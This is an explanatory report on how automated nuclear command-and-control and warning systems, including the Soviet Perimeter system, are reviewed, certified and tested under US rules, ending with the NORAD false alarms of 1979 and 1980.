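# Testing automated nuclear command and control systems before they are fielded

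## What automated launch-related systems do and what a test must show

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, procedures and equipment that a nuclear-armed state uses to detect an attack, support its leader's decision and carry a launch order to its forces. Computers have done part of this work for more than half a century. They process radar and satellite data, calculate where incoming missiles will land, present options and transmit orders. Some states could automate more of this work, including the launch itself.

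*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) uses *automated launch system* to mean a computer system that could launch nuclear weapons with no further human action once someone has turned it on. Very few systems fit that description, and perhaps none in service does. A *launch-related system* is any system whose output can lead to, delay or block a launch. This much wider category includes the software that judges whether a flash seen from orbit is a rocket and the program that drafts a list of options for a president. No two states have ever fought a nuclear war with each other, so evidence of how these systems would behave in one has to come from tests.

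### From sensor to launch crew

American launch detection starts with infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket motor, and radars, which then track the missile. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes the next steps, though much of the process is secret and some of the description is inferred from open documents. Processing units search the data for signs of a launch. The system automatically raises an alert if the data cross a preset threshold and at least two independent sensor systems have detected the same threat. The alert goes to command centres such as the National Military Command Center, where officers compare it with other sources before they pass it up the chain of command. By then, software has calculated each weapon's trajectory, impact point and time to impact, and other software presents options and their consequences.

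Once the US president orders a launch, pre-programmed systems compose the Emergency Action Message, the coded message that carries the order, and several networks broadcast it. These include very-low-frequency transmitters, which reach submerged submarines, and aircraft, which relay orders if an attack has destroyed the ground stations. The crew that receives the message checks that it is authentic and carries out the launch. People thus assess the warning, decide whether to launch and carry out the launch, while computers perform most of the steps in between. Even the older network was partly autonomous. The Strategic Air Command's 1968 system needed a person to start it, but, as Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) point out in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, it could then transmit the message even if the command centres no longer existed.

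Soviet designers gave machines more to do. They first planned a visual channel through which an operator would help evaluate what the warning satellites detected, but later dropped it. According to Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, the chief designers reasoned that highly qualified professionals write the decision algorithm and repeatedly verify and improve it, while an operator has less training and has emotions. The warning system now changes the threat level automatically. The operator reports over a separate channel that a warning has gone out, and may argue that it is an error. This design is justified only if the algorithm was verified well.

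According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a book chapter on the Soviet and Russian forces, the supreme commander could give a launch order only after the warning system had transmitted a "missile attack" signal, normally one that radars had confirmed. For a first strike, officers would have to generate the signal by hand, on the orders of both the supreme commander and the defence minister. Command posts probably have to confirm a satellite warning before passing it on, but a warning with more than some minimum number of indications might go to the top of the chain of command automatically. If so, a false warning of many missiles would go through fewer human checks than a false warning of one or two.

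In the 1960s a Soviet launch order would have gone out over the general-purpose military communication system (Podvig, 2025). By the 1980s it had its own automated network. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, gave the timings in a 1992 interview published in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). Satellites detected a launch about 30 minutes before impact, and radar confirmed it at about 14 minutes. The order took 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to every launch site, and the missiles needed 60 seconds to get ready. If the leadership took ten minutes to decide after radar confirmation, about two minutes and 47 seconds would remain before impact.

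Transmission used only 13 seconds of the 14 minutes, so speeding it up would save almost no time. A faster response would require confirming the attack sooner or shortening the leader's ten minutes.

### Rules and learning, advice and authority

Nearly all the automation described so far follows fixed "if this, then that" rules written by engineers. Such systems do well in predictable settings but often badly in novel ones, because they have only the rules that someone thought of. A *learned component* is software whose behaviour comes from training data rather than from rules written by programmers. It can find patterns that no one would have thought to write down, but it gives reviewers no rules to read and dispute. Horowitz and colleagues judged in 2019 that machine learning was too immature to run nuclear operations independently of people. American commanders now want it for the narrower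 job of processing data and supporting decisions. Saltini and colleagues report that in 2025 General Anthony Cotton, the head of US Strategic Command, described AI as central to modernising NC3 in this way, with humans keeping the final judgement on nuclear use.

A system's authority doesn't depend on its sophistication, since a simple timer can have authority to launch and a very sophisticated model may only advise. The Soviet program VRYAN is a good reason not to assume that advisory systems need less testing. The KGB, the Soviet security service, built it to track the balance of forces with the United States and to warn when a pre-emptive strike would become necessary. It had no power to launch anything. But intelligence officers tended to send in reports that suited their leaders' belief that Washington was seeking a first-strike advantage. The program turned these reports into numbers,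 which heightened the leaders' fears in the early 1980s. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that leaders trained mostly as engineers found the figures especially persuasive. The program could have misled them even if all its calculations were correct, so a test of the software alone would have missed the fault.

The Russian "missile attack" signal cannot launch a missile, but a launch order cannot go out without it. An error in the signal can therefore allow a mistaken launch or block a proper one.

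### Perimeter

The nearest thing to an automated launch system that any state is known to have built is the Soviet Perimeter, also called the Dead Hand. The American analyst Bruce Blair brought it to public notice in 1993. Put together from several accounts, it works like this:

1. *Activation.* In peacetime the system is off. In a crisis the supreme commander turns it on.
2. *Sensing.* Detectors for light, radiation, ground shock and air pressure watch for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
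3. *Checking the link.* If they register an explosion, the system checks whether it can still communicate with the General Staff. It then waits for an order to halt, for a set time that different accounts put at anything from about 15 minutes to an hour.
4. *Transfer of authority.* If no such order comes, launch authority passes to duty officers in an underground bunker, past all the usual layers of command.
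5. *Launch.* The officers fire command rockets, which broadcast the launch order and the authorisation codes over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos can then launch with no action by their own crews.

Only the beginning and end of this account are well sourced. The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in a 2011 newspaper interview, which Ryabikhin cites, that Perimeter exists and is on duty. There is also physical evidence for the command rockets. Blair (1993) recounts in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that US intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles launched 40 minutes apart on 13 November 1984. The Independent identified one as a communications rocket and the other as an SS-18 missile fired by remote control. It reported that Blair relied on interviews with Russian scientists who had developed the system and on partial corroboration from US officials.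 A launch like this tests step 5, but it cannot show whether the sensors would distinguish an attack from something else or whether the waiting period would end when it should.

Sources disagree about step 4. Korobushin said in 1992 that there was "no need for anyone to push a button." Horowitz and colleagues describe a human in the bunker with the final say, but their source for that detail is a 2009 magazine article. Two other Soviet insiders said that the dead hand was studied but never deployed, though they may have meant only a fully automatic version. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* reconciles these accounts most neatly. It reports that the designers planned an automatic mode, but that by all indications the Soviet Union never deployed it. That is probably right, but according to the chapter's notes, almost no information about the Russian system is available.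 The notes also rely on Blair's own later work, so the accounts agree partly because they share sources.

If the chapter is right, "semi-automated" is a fair label. People turn the system on beforehand, machines do the sensing, check the link and shift the authority, and then people fire the rockets. If Korobushin's version is right, people only turn the system on, and Perimeter meets the full definition of an automated launch system.

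Korobushin's interviewer also asked whether an earthquake could set the system off. Korobushin replied that it was not on and would be activated only in a crisis. That does not explain how the sensors would respond to an earthquake during a crisis, which is the case a tester would care about.

### The dispute over automating more

The case for more automation starts with the concern that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones could leave so little warning that a first strike destroys the command system before anyone can respond, or rushes leaders into a bad decision. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed in the online magazine *War on the Rocks* that the United States build a dead hand of its own. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) summarise the reasoning in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*: a country that fears losing its leadership to a stronger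 nuclear power may automate so that it can retaliate fast enough. An attacker certain of retaliation has less reason to attack.

Former Soviet officers gave interviewers a subtler argument, that Perimeter was meant to influence their own leaders more than the Americans. That would explain why Moscow kept it secret. A leader who knows that retaliation will happen anyway can wait when a warning is ambiguous, rather than launch for fear of losing the missiles. This seems the best of the arguments, because the automation makes it easier for leaders to wait.

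A state might also automate nuclear launch to make its threats more credible, since a threat is easier to believe when no one can call it off. Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public about an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia, in which Russia threatened nuclear use if NATO intervened. When the threat was automated, the public was over 13 percentage points more likely to believe it. The parliamentarians were nine points more willing to back down, even though on average they did not find the automated threat more credible. The effect is modest and somewhat inconsistent, and Schwartz and Horowitz think no state should act on it.

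The main argument against automation is that the machine will eventually be wrong, and the person who might have noticed will have been removed. In 1983 a Soviet officer disbelieved a computer that was reporting American missiles, but a fully automatic system has no officer to do this. Its rules cover only the situations their writers foresaw, and there are no records of real nuclear attacks from which to write better rules or train a model. Hackers may also break into the system, and errors spread at machine speed. In 2010, automated trading helped wipe out hundreds of billions of dollars of share value within minutes, a loss the market could recover from, unlike the destruction of a city.

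For a state with a secure retaliatory force, the case against automating retaliation looks much stronger than the case for it. Such a state gains little, since its enemy already expects retaliation, and it takes on the full risk of error. The choice is harder for a state that could lose its leaders and its forces in a single attack. It could instead give reserve command centres launch authority in advance, as the Russian system also does. This leaves the final decision to a human but requires trusting officers who might act on their own. The United States, Britain, France and China have made public commitments of some kind to human control, but Russia has not.

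### Positive and negative control

*Positive control* is assurance that weapons will be used when properly ordered, and *negative control* is assurance that they will not be used without a proper order. The political scientist Scott Sagan called the demand for both the "always/never" dilemma and thought that no organisation could fully meet it.

Perimeter's rejected automatic mode shows why positive and negative control conflict. In an ordinary chain of command, if the radio link to the leadership breaks, no order arrives and nothing launches. This prevents a mistaken launch, but it is a failure of positive control because a real order would not get through either. In the automatic mode, the activated system would launch the command rockets unless it received a stop order, so killing the leadership could no longer prevent retaliation. But a broken link would also lead to a launch, because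 the stop order that the designers had kept for false alarms could not get through. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the decision on deployment took into account the chance that no one would be able to stop the sequence.

### What a test has to show

Test engineers distinguish *verification*, which is checking whether a system was built to its specification, from *validation*, which is checking whether the specification and the system built to it meet the real need. Suppose a specification for a Perimeter-like system calls for a trigger when light, radiation and air pressure all pass certain values. A laboratory can verify this by exposing the detectors to those values. Validation is harder, because testers must determine whether those readings really mean that the country is under attack, and not that one of its own warheads has exploded by accident.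 A system that passes verification could still mistake such an accident for an attack, with catastrophic results.

Tests also differ in when they take place and who operates the system. In a *developmental test*, usually engineers operate the system during design to find faults and check specifications. In an *operational test*, typical users operate it under realistic conditions so that testers can judge whether it is fit for service. A warning display that works well for its designer may confuse a tired officer on a night shift, and only an operational test is likely to reveal this.

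Whatever the system, a test programme has four questions to answer.

A test must show that the system acts when it should. A warning system can fail by missing a real attack, and the same kind of failure occurs later in the launch process if an order never reaches its crew. According to Horowitz and colleagues, Chinese officials worry more about a missed attack, while American officials worry more about a false alarm. The two countries could therefore set different thresholds on identical equipment and each count the result as a pass.

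*Does the system refrain from acting when it should?* A false alarm is a report of an attack that is not happening. Testers can list the kinds of attack they expect and simulate each one, but they have no such list of the harmless events that might look like an attack.

A test must also show whether the system works as intended under attack. Explosions, jamming and lost command posts can defeat several safeguards at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. For example, Perimeter requires two signs before it transfers launch authority, an explosion and a dead communications link. A single accidental detonation near Moscow might produce both, so the two checks may not be independent. Tests that disable one component at a time would not reveal this.

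A test must show that people can overrule the system in time, not just that the console has a stop button. On Korobushin's figures, officers who discover an error after a ten-minute deliberation have about four minutes before the first warheads would land if the attack were real, and the pressure to launch is greatest at that point. The test must therefore run under time pressure, with the people who would be on duty, and measure how long they take to notice the error, decide to intervene and get a stop order through to the machine.

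## The reviews and certificates required before fielding

Two sets of rules can apply to an American launch-related system before it enters service. One covers weapons that can select and attack targets on their own, and the other covers equipment and software that handle nuclear weapons. Both concentrate on what happens after a person has decided to use force. Warning software is used before that decision, and much of it seems to fall outside both sets.

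### The directive on autonomous weapons

The general rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It classes a weapon system as autonomous if the system can choose targets and attack them on its own after someone has switched it on. A weapon that an operator can override still counts as autonomous. The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which its glossary does not define. The directive does not mention NC3.

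Whether the directive covers an automated launch system depends on who counts as choosing the targets, since the system's missiles would presumably fly to targets that war planners had picked long before. The directive has a separate category for semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected but may automate when to fire. Read literally, this could let an automated launch system with a fixed target list pass as semi-autonomous and skip the directive's senior review. That reading is probably wrong, but the objection to it depends on only two words. The operator has to keep control over selecting targets "for engagement", and a planner who adds a missile base to a list in peacetime has not decided to attack it.

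Warning software is an easier case because the directive applies only to weapon systems, and a program that classifies infrared flashes is not a weapon in any ordinary sense. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, objects to a similar gap in conventional warfare. It argues that people still apply the definition to drones and munitions, although software that fuses sensor data, assigns targets and decides when to strike could meet it equally well. On that view, the definition would cover an automated launch system. It would probably not cover a warning program that only reports to an officer, because the program neither selects a target nor attacks one.

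For the systems it does cover, the directive requires verification and validation of hardware and software, followed by realistic developmental and operational tests. The tests must give enough confidence that the weapon works against an adaptive enemy and completes an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request operator input. Testers must also analyse unanticipated behaviour, test repeatedly against cyber attack, and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram any AI on new data. The directive sets no failure rate for these requirements, but it assigns a senior research official to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

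It does explain that "minimizing" failure means reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission. A programme need not seek the lowest possible risk by building a weapon that never engages. This is sensible for a gun that shoots down incoming rockets. For a launch system, it restates the conflict between positive and negative control, and someone still has to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

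After a system passes its first operational test, later software changes go through further verification and testing to check that they have not degraded critical safety features. Testers look for any new operating state, meaning a new condition that the system can be in. If a change alters how the system moves between states, the whole system may need another operational test. The owner must also watch for changes in the system's surroundings that call for more testing. This duty would suit warning software well, since a detection program can stay the same for years while the rockets and satellites around it change.

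Autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The first approval comes from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. At that stage the programme needs only a plan for testing. For the second approval, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials then verify that testing has assessed the system under realistic conditions, including enemy action, and has shown that engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly. They also check that trained operators can understand the controls and switch functions off.

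Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attack by targeting equipment rather than people. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) counted the waiver among the directive's significant loopholes, but it applies only to the senior review and leaves the directive's separate testing requirements in place.

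There is also reason to doubt that any weapon has ever gone through the review. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson told the trade publication Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet had to undergo it. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that it was still unclear whether any had. Without a public record of cases, it is hard to judge how strict the review would be in a nuclear case.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline, which passed on 3 September, and required annual reviews after that. In late July the legal-affairs site Just Security described the update as pending. No new version appears to have come out by early October, so the 2023 text seems to be still in force.

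### Four standards, all about prevention

The nuclear rules start from four surety standards, surety being the Pentagon's word for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under proper authority. Each standard calls for "positive measures", which are safeguards that someone has deliberately put in place. The measures must:

- prevent a weapon in an accident, or one that a crew has jettisoned, from producing a nuclear yield, which the standard equates to four pounds of TNT;
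- prevent anyone from deliberately prearming, arming, launching or releasing a weapon, except under emergency war orders or at the direction of competent authority;
- prevent all of those actions from happening inadvertently, in normal conditions and in credible abnormal ones;
- keep the weapons secure.

The four surety standards deal almost entirely with negative control, so a missile that could never launch would satisfy all four. Nuclear certification as a whole also considers whether a weapon is reliable and compatible with the aircraft or missile that carries it.

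The second standard would be hard to apply to an automated launch system. The launch would be deliberate, so a competent authority would have to direct it. The only person who could have done so is whoever switched the system on, perhaps hours earlier and before any attack. Lawyers could argue that switching it on counted as direction, but the standard's wording doesn't settle whether it does.

To prove that a system meets the standards, an Air Force programme first writes a Certification Requirements Plan, using the framework in a Department of Defense technical standard. It then designs, analyses and tests the equipment and gives the evidence to independent reviewers. According to an older Department of Defense safety manual, the reviewers then make a recommendation, and the service either certifies the item or sends the package back for more work. When a design passes, the Air Force Safety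 Center issues a certification letter.

Safety study groups look at the weapon system as a whole. The Department of Defense manual requires them to identify any safety criteria that a programme has not met or that have been waived. Listing the waivers is useful because exceptions that each looked harmless may seem more worrying when seen together. A further study before the system becomes operational examines its procedures and how crews will use it. The Department of the Air Force (2023) has since substantially revised its own instruction on these studies.

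In the older manual, the Department of Defense also acknowledged that testers had exposed weapons to as many individual conditions as they could, but had not extensively tested credible combinations of abnormal conditions, such as a crash followed by a fire. Testers may have done more since, but common-cause failures tend to come from such combinations.

### How the Air Force checks nuclear software

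The main document for software is AFMAN 91-119, the Department of the Air Force's 60-page manual *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), amended in August 2022. Safety engineers were rewriting it in June 2025. The new version was due later that year, according to Air Force Materiel Command's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025), so some details may have changed since.

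The manual is organised around Critical Signals, which are the actions and messages that ready a nuclear weapon for use or make it safe again. They include the code that authorises use, the prearming signal, the ignition of a ground-launched missile's motors, release from an aircraft, arming, and the safing command, which returns a weapon to a safe state. The signals that ready a weapon must start with "human intent", meaning the action of an authorised person. The programme has to trace each signal from that person to the weapon, list all the components in between, work out how each could affect the signal, and show how the design protects the signal.

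Components on this path differ in how much harm they can do. A converter that passes on an encrypted signal it cannot interpret has no way to change the signal meaningfully, and the manual does not treat the converter as a safety risk. A program that creates the signal or checks its validity is much more dangerous. The Safety Center's nuclear branch decides which of three checks each piece of software needs.

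| Check | Typical software | What it has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis | Creates, validates or can alter a Critical Signal | The software does what it should and nothing that could violate nuclear safety, even if someone has tampered with it |
| Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation | Passes signals along, or supplies targeting or navigation data | The software performs its required functions and meets the safety criteria |
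| Nuclear Safety Regression Testing | An update that leaves nuclear code alone but might affect it | The update has not disturbed Critical Signals or safing commands |

Developers can run the regression tests themselves, but a separate team must do the cross-check and the technical evaluation. The manual requires the developers and the checkers to belong to different companies, or to parts of government with no common boss below the head of a major command or agency. A developer cannot take on a former checker for at least three years. The checkers get programming tools from the original suppliers, not from the developer. They keep their test methods to themselves, and their fault reports must not reveal which procedure found the fault. If a fault looks like sabotage, they report it directly to the Safety Center.

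The checkers must examine the source code, not just the documentation. They should then compile the program themselves and compare the result, bit for bit, with the version the developer delivered. This guards against a developer who submits clean code for inspection and a different program for installation. The final checks take place on hardware equivalent to the production model, or on a simulation that demonstrably matches it. Checkers run the software as well as read it because, according to the manual, inspection can generally show that code complies with the rules, but running it is more likely to reveal strange behaviour, especially in a complex system.

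Learned components fit this scheme badly. The manual counts data files and external parameters that affect how a weapon system operates as software, so the trained values inside a neural network would seem to count too. But source code should be "intelligible and easily audited". An analyst can read the short program that runs a neural network, but reading the millions of numbers that determine its output won't show that it has no unwanted behaviour, which is what the cross-check is supposed to establish. The rule should keep learned components away from the launch signal for now if the Safety Center applies it strictly.

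The manual also treats software's failure to pass on an operator's valid command as a reliability problem and not generally a safety one, but it counts a failure to pass on the withdrawal of that command as a safety problem. It suggests placing a small, simple device between the main processor and the weapon to shut off the critical functions if regular "keep alive" messages stopped. Silence would therefore make the weapon safe, whereas in Perimeter's rejected automatic mode it would have led to a launch.

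Programmes can avoid the strictest requirements in several ways. A programme that can't comply with a requirement may seek a deviation. If current development standards aren't feasible for older certified software, the developer can keep to the standard under which it was first written, and the manual's examples include a standard from the 1980s. Some commercial software that runs supporting facilities is exempt if it has been on the market for at least five years and the Air Force uses it as its makers designed it. Each exception is reasonable on its own, but they mean that a certificate may be based on newer rules for one component and much older ones for another.

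### Where the software rules begin

The manual covers software that handles data to target, prearm, arm, launch, release, authorise or monitor the use of a nuclear weapon, but the list doesn't include attack warning. The manual's treatment of aircraft mission-planning software helps explain why. That software needs no nuclear safety design certification, because an operator later enters the targeting data into the weapon system and so supplies the human intent.

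The same reasoning would apply if the president believed a false alarm and ordered a launch. The order would be authentic, the crew would have proper authority, and the certified software would carry the signal as designed. No Critical Signal would have gone wrong, so a launch-related system could cause its worst possible accident while fully complying with the software manual.

The manual might still cover some warning software, because it also applies to programs that connect to covered software. Such connections may require regression testing, and the Safety Center decides what applies to each program. A warning program with a direct data link to a launch system could be covered this way. One that only displays a message on an officer's screen probably wouldn't be, even though the officer acts on it.

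### Numbers for warheads, rules for software

Warhead designers work to numerical limits that Carl Walske, the defense secretary's adviser on atomic energy, set in 1968. The probability of an accidental nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million per accident in abnormal conditions such as a crash or fire. Both limits apply before a warhead has received the signals that would ready it for use.

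Because of that condition, the limits cover only a warhead going off by itself. They do not cover a warhead that works correctly after a computer mistakenly sends it a valid set of signals, or a deliberate launch in response to a false alarm.

The general standards and verification rules in the Air Force's software manual set requirements for design, independence and analysis, but no comparable probability. This is partly because software fails differently from hardware. Engineers can heat a few hundred switches until they fail, estimate a failure rate, and combine it with the rate for a second switch that works on another principle. A programming error causes a failure every time the conditions that trigger it occur, and identical copies of the program fail together. Establishing a believable failure probability as low as one in a billion for software would take an impractical amount of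 testing.

It's reasonable for the software manual not to give a number. But it would be a mistake to quote the warhead figures as the safety level of the whole arsenal, because a president could launch a thousand compliant warheads on a false warning without breaching Walske's limits.

### The test director

Systems must undergo operational testing as well as safety certification. The individual services carry out the tests, and the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees them for major programmes and any others that the office selects. The director approves the test plans and reports to the defense secretary and Congress on the results and whether the tests were adequate. By law, a major programme cannot normally go beyond limited production until its operational testing is complete. The director cannot veto a system, though, so an unfavourable report affects the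 system only if someone with more power acts on it.

For autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 also requires the office to oversee the development of standards for realistic tests, set standards for the data that programmes collect after fielding, and judge whether testing has given sufficient confidence that failures are unlikely and limited. Programmes outside the director's oversight must still test their weapons, but the director does not approve their plans.

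In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, citing redundant work, ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive, roughly half its previous size, and ended its contractor support. The office kept its legal duties, so far fewer people now have to produce the same reports. It will probably oversee fewer programmes or study each one less closely. NC3 seems particularly exposed because its test results are mostly classified, so outside experts cannot make up for the lost scrutiny. The classification also makes it hard to tell from outside whether any particular NC3 test has suffered.

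### What the rules say about AI in NC3

In section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. It names three: the functioning of weapon systems, the validation of communications from command authorities, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use requires positive human action. Although the section is enacted law, it only states a policy. It sets no test, names no official to approve a system, and attaches no consequence to a failure. It also protects human action in carrying out the decision more clearly than it protects the information on which the president decides.

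In October 2024, the framework accompanying National Security Memorandum 25, President Biden's memorandum on AI, prohibited agencies from using AI to remove a human from the loop for actions critical to informing or executing the president's decisions on nuclear use. The prohibition also covered warning and decision support, because these inform the president's decisions. The White House rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance" in June 2026. If the framework counts as associated guidance, which seems likely, the prohibition has lapsed. The memorandum's replacement does not mention nuclear weapons, though it calls for a classified annex that might.

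The 2026 memorandum requires rigorous testing of AI for national security. It ordered agencies to submit standard methods for testing and validation within 120 days, by early October, and called for an AI test range if money is available. It also instructs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and to make the most advanced models broadly available without delay. Good test methods could serve both aims, but agencies could also neglect them to meet the deadlines.

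Another new rule covers AI used to write software, rather than AI that runs inside it. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 treats AI-generated code as unverified input. The code must be reviewed about as rigorously as code written by a person, and a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a security- or safety-critical function. Development teams must also record which models they used. If the instruction applies to NC3, it matters because even a program that runs entirely on rules can contain rules written by AI.

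Some government guidance already governed AI in NC3 in 2025, when the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that works on nuclear policy, claimed that none did. Section 1638 was law, the 2024 framework was in force, and the Air Force's software manual applied to anything on the path of a launch signal, whether or not it used AI. The claim was close to right about testing, though, because none of those documents specifies how many false alarms a learned warning program may raise, what data to test it on, or how much worse it may perform under attack before it fails. If the 2024 prohibition is indeed no longer in force, the claim is closer to the truth now than it was in 2025.

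Other nuclear states publish much less. Britain's Ministry of Defence issued a directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, in 2024, but it covers defence in general. Britain and France made a public commitment to human control jointly with the United States in 2022, and China made one in November 2024. These commitments concern who makes the decision but don't specify how to test the machines that inform it. For Russia, the best public evidence is still the Soviet designers' assurance about their warning algorithm, which outsiders can't judge without the test results.

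### One change to warning software

Suppose engineers lower the brightness threshold in the program that determines whether an infrared flash is a missile, so that it can detect missiles with dimmer motors. The change is small, perhaps a single number, and an AI coding tool suggested it. It makes a missed attack less likely but a false alarm more likely.

The programme first reviews the code. If the September 2026 instruction applies and someone has classified the threshold as safety-critical, a person has to approve the change. If the team treats the threshold as a routine setting, this requirement may not apply, although the ordinary code review still does.

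Directive 3000.09 comes next, but the programme's lawyers would probably conclude that it doesn't apply because the warning program is not a weapon system. The update would then be exempt from both the directive's testing rules and the senior review, and nobody would have to ask for a waiver. If the lawyers decided that the directive did apply, the program would need the senior review only if it could select and engage targets by itself, and even then the review could be waived for an urgent need.

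The nuclear safety check depends on how the software connects to the rest of the system. If its output only appears on a screen, the Safety Center may have nothing to certify. If it feeds other software that handles a launch signal, the center could require regression tests. Those tests would show whether the update had disturbed the signal, but not whether the new threshold makes the software misclassify sunlight on clouds as a missile. The program could also request a deviation from a requirement it cannot meet.

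The remaining step, operational testing, is the most likely to expose the problem. Crews could run the new version against recorded data and simulated attacks and count the false alarms and missed attacks. The test director would approve the plan only if the office oversees the programme. Officials might decide that a one-number change doesn't justify a new operational test, but Strategic Command, which has its own instruction on testing, might require one anyway.

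The update could get through most of these steps without anyone formally waiving a rule if someone classified the program as something other than a weapon, the threshold as a setting, or the change as minor. By contrast, if one number changed in the software that creates a launch signal, a separate organisation would normally have to examine the source code, look for sabotage, and analyse the software that connects to it.

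## False alarms in warning computers and the testing changes that followed

The best-documented failures of warning computers happened at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. On 9 November 1979 and on 3 and 6 June 1980, its computers sent American commanders false reports of Soviet missile attacks. Two senators, Congress's auditors and the Air Force investigated, and declassified letters and memos have since added details that officials withheld at the time. Public evidence about the Soviet and Russian alarms consists mostly of memoirs and interviews.

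### How NORAD handled a warning

In 1980 the warning satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which scanned for submarine-launched missiles, sent data directly to four command posts: NORAD; the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and a reserve centre in Maryland. The other sensors sent data only to NORAD, which analysed it and passed on the results. An officer at Strategic Air Command could therefore compare two versions of the same events, one directly from the sensors and one from NORAD.

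When something looked suspicious, the duty officers at the four posts held a conference call. In their Senate investigation, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 1,544 routine calls and 78 about possible threats to North America in 1979, then 2,159 routine calls and 69 about possible threats in the first half of 1980. That makes 147 calls about possible threats in eighteen months, or about two a week. If NORAD's commander thought a threat might be real, the next step was a threat assessment conference with senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. There were four of these in the same period. The last step was a missile attack conference with the president, which had never happened.

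Two of the four threat assessment conferences began when sensors detected real objects. In October 1979 a radar picked up a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit and reported it as a launch. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and the possible paths of one seemed to reach the United States. The other two, in November 1979 and June 1980, began with false data from NORAD's own equipment.

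NORAD spokesmen told the senators that its computers and communications equipment sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year. They could only estimate, because NORAD had kept no records of such errors before June 1980. Engineers therefore had no measured failure rate to compare with that of a new or repaired system.

### Accepted with two years of testing left

NORAD's warnings ran on a system called 427M, which consisted of 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions. The Air Force began the programme in 1968 and originally scheduled it to be ready in 1976. In September 1978 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned that the programme was in trouble. Cost overruns had by then passed $100 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Information Processing Improvement Program* (1978).

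GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) attributes the trouble to divided management and a 1970 order that NORAD use the military's standard command computers. Eight contractors answered to four Air Force contract offices, only one of which was at NORAD. The standard computers were not designed to process data as it arrived, and NORAD spent nearly $3 million a year making their software respond quickly enough. It also postponed 49 warning requirements indefinitely because the computers lacked capacity.

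GAO recommended unified management, better computers and a reliable power supply. According to GAO's *Missile System Review* (1981), the Air Force did not act effectively on this advice and accepted "the deficient system" in September 1979.

Before the false alarms, GAO had warned about capacity, management and electrical power. Its later investigation instead blamed the alarms on faulty procedures and too few checks on outgoing messages, so better computers might have failed in the same ways.

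On GAO's schedule, the 427M equipment went into operation in September 1979, 26 months before testing was due to finish in November 1981. A typical system needed six months for that stage. The plan therefore had engineers spend more than two years testing a system that was already being used to detect a Soviet attack. All three false attack reports came during that period.

In December 1979, Senator Hart asked NORAD's officers why they had allowed development tests on computers that handled live warnings. They answered that NORAD had recommended a separate, isolated computer for testing, but the request had failed for "lack of funds", according to a document described in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

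### The simulated attack of 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, engineers were testing the 427M computers with software that simulated a Soviet missile attack. Somehow the simulated data reached the live warning display at NORAD, and the same mass attack appeared on screens at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. NORAD alerted its interceptor force and launched ten fighters. The president's airborne command post took off from Andrews Air Force Base without him aboard.

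The warning sensors themselves showed no launch. NORAD officers later told Hart that almost from the start they had thought there was "a very high probability" that the warning was false. They may well have thought so, but they were defending their own performance, and eleven aircraft had taken off.

According to the National Security Archive, a simulation was already running on the computers as part of a test when it moved "inexplicably" into the live display. The Archive calls the most common account, that someone loaded the wrong tape, a distortion. Newspapers got that account from Pentagon briefings, and it still appears in histories.

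NORAD's own investigators also could not explain the false alarm after four months of work and a final test on 14 February 1980. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that they could not reproduce the exact failure of a device called the Message Generator Recorder. He left open whether the cause was "human error computer error or a combination of both".

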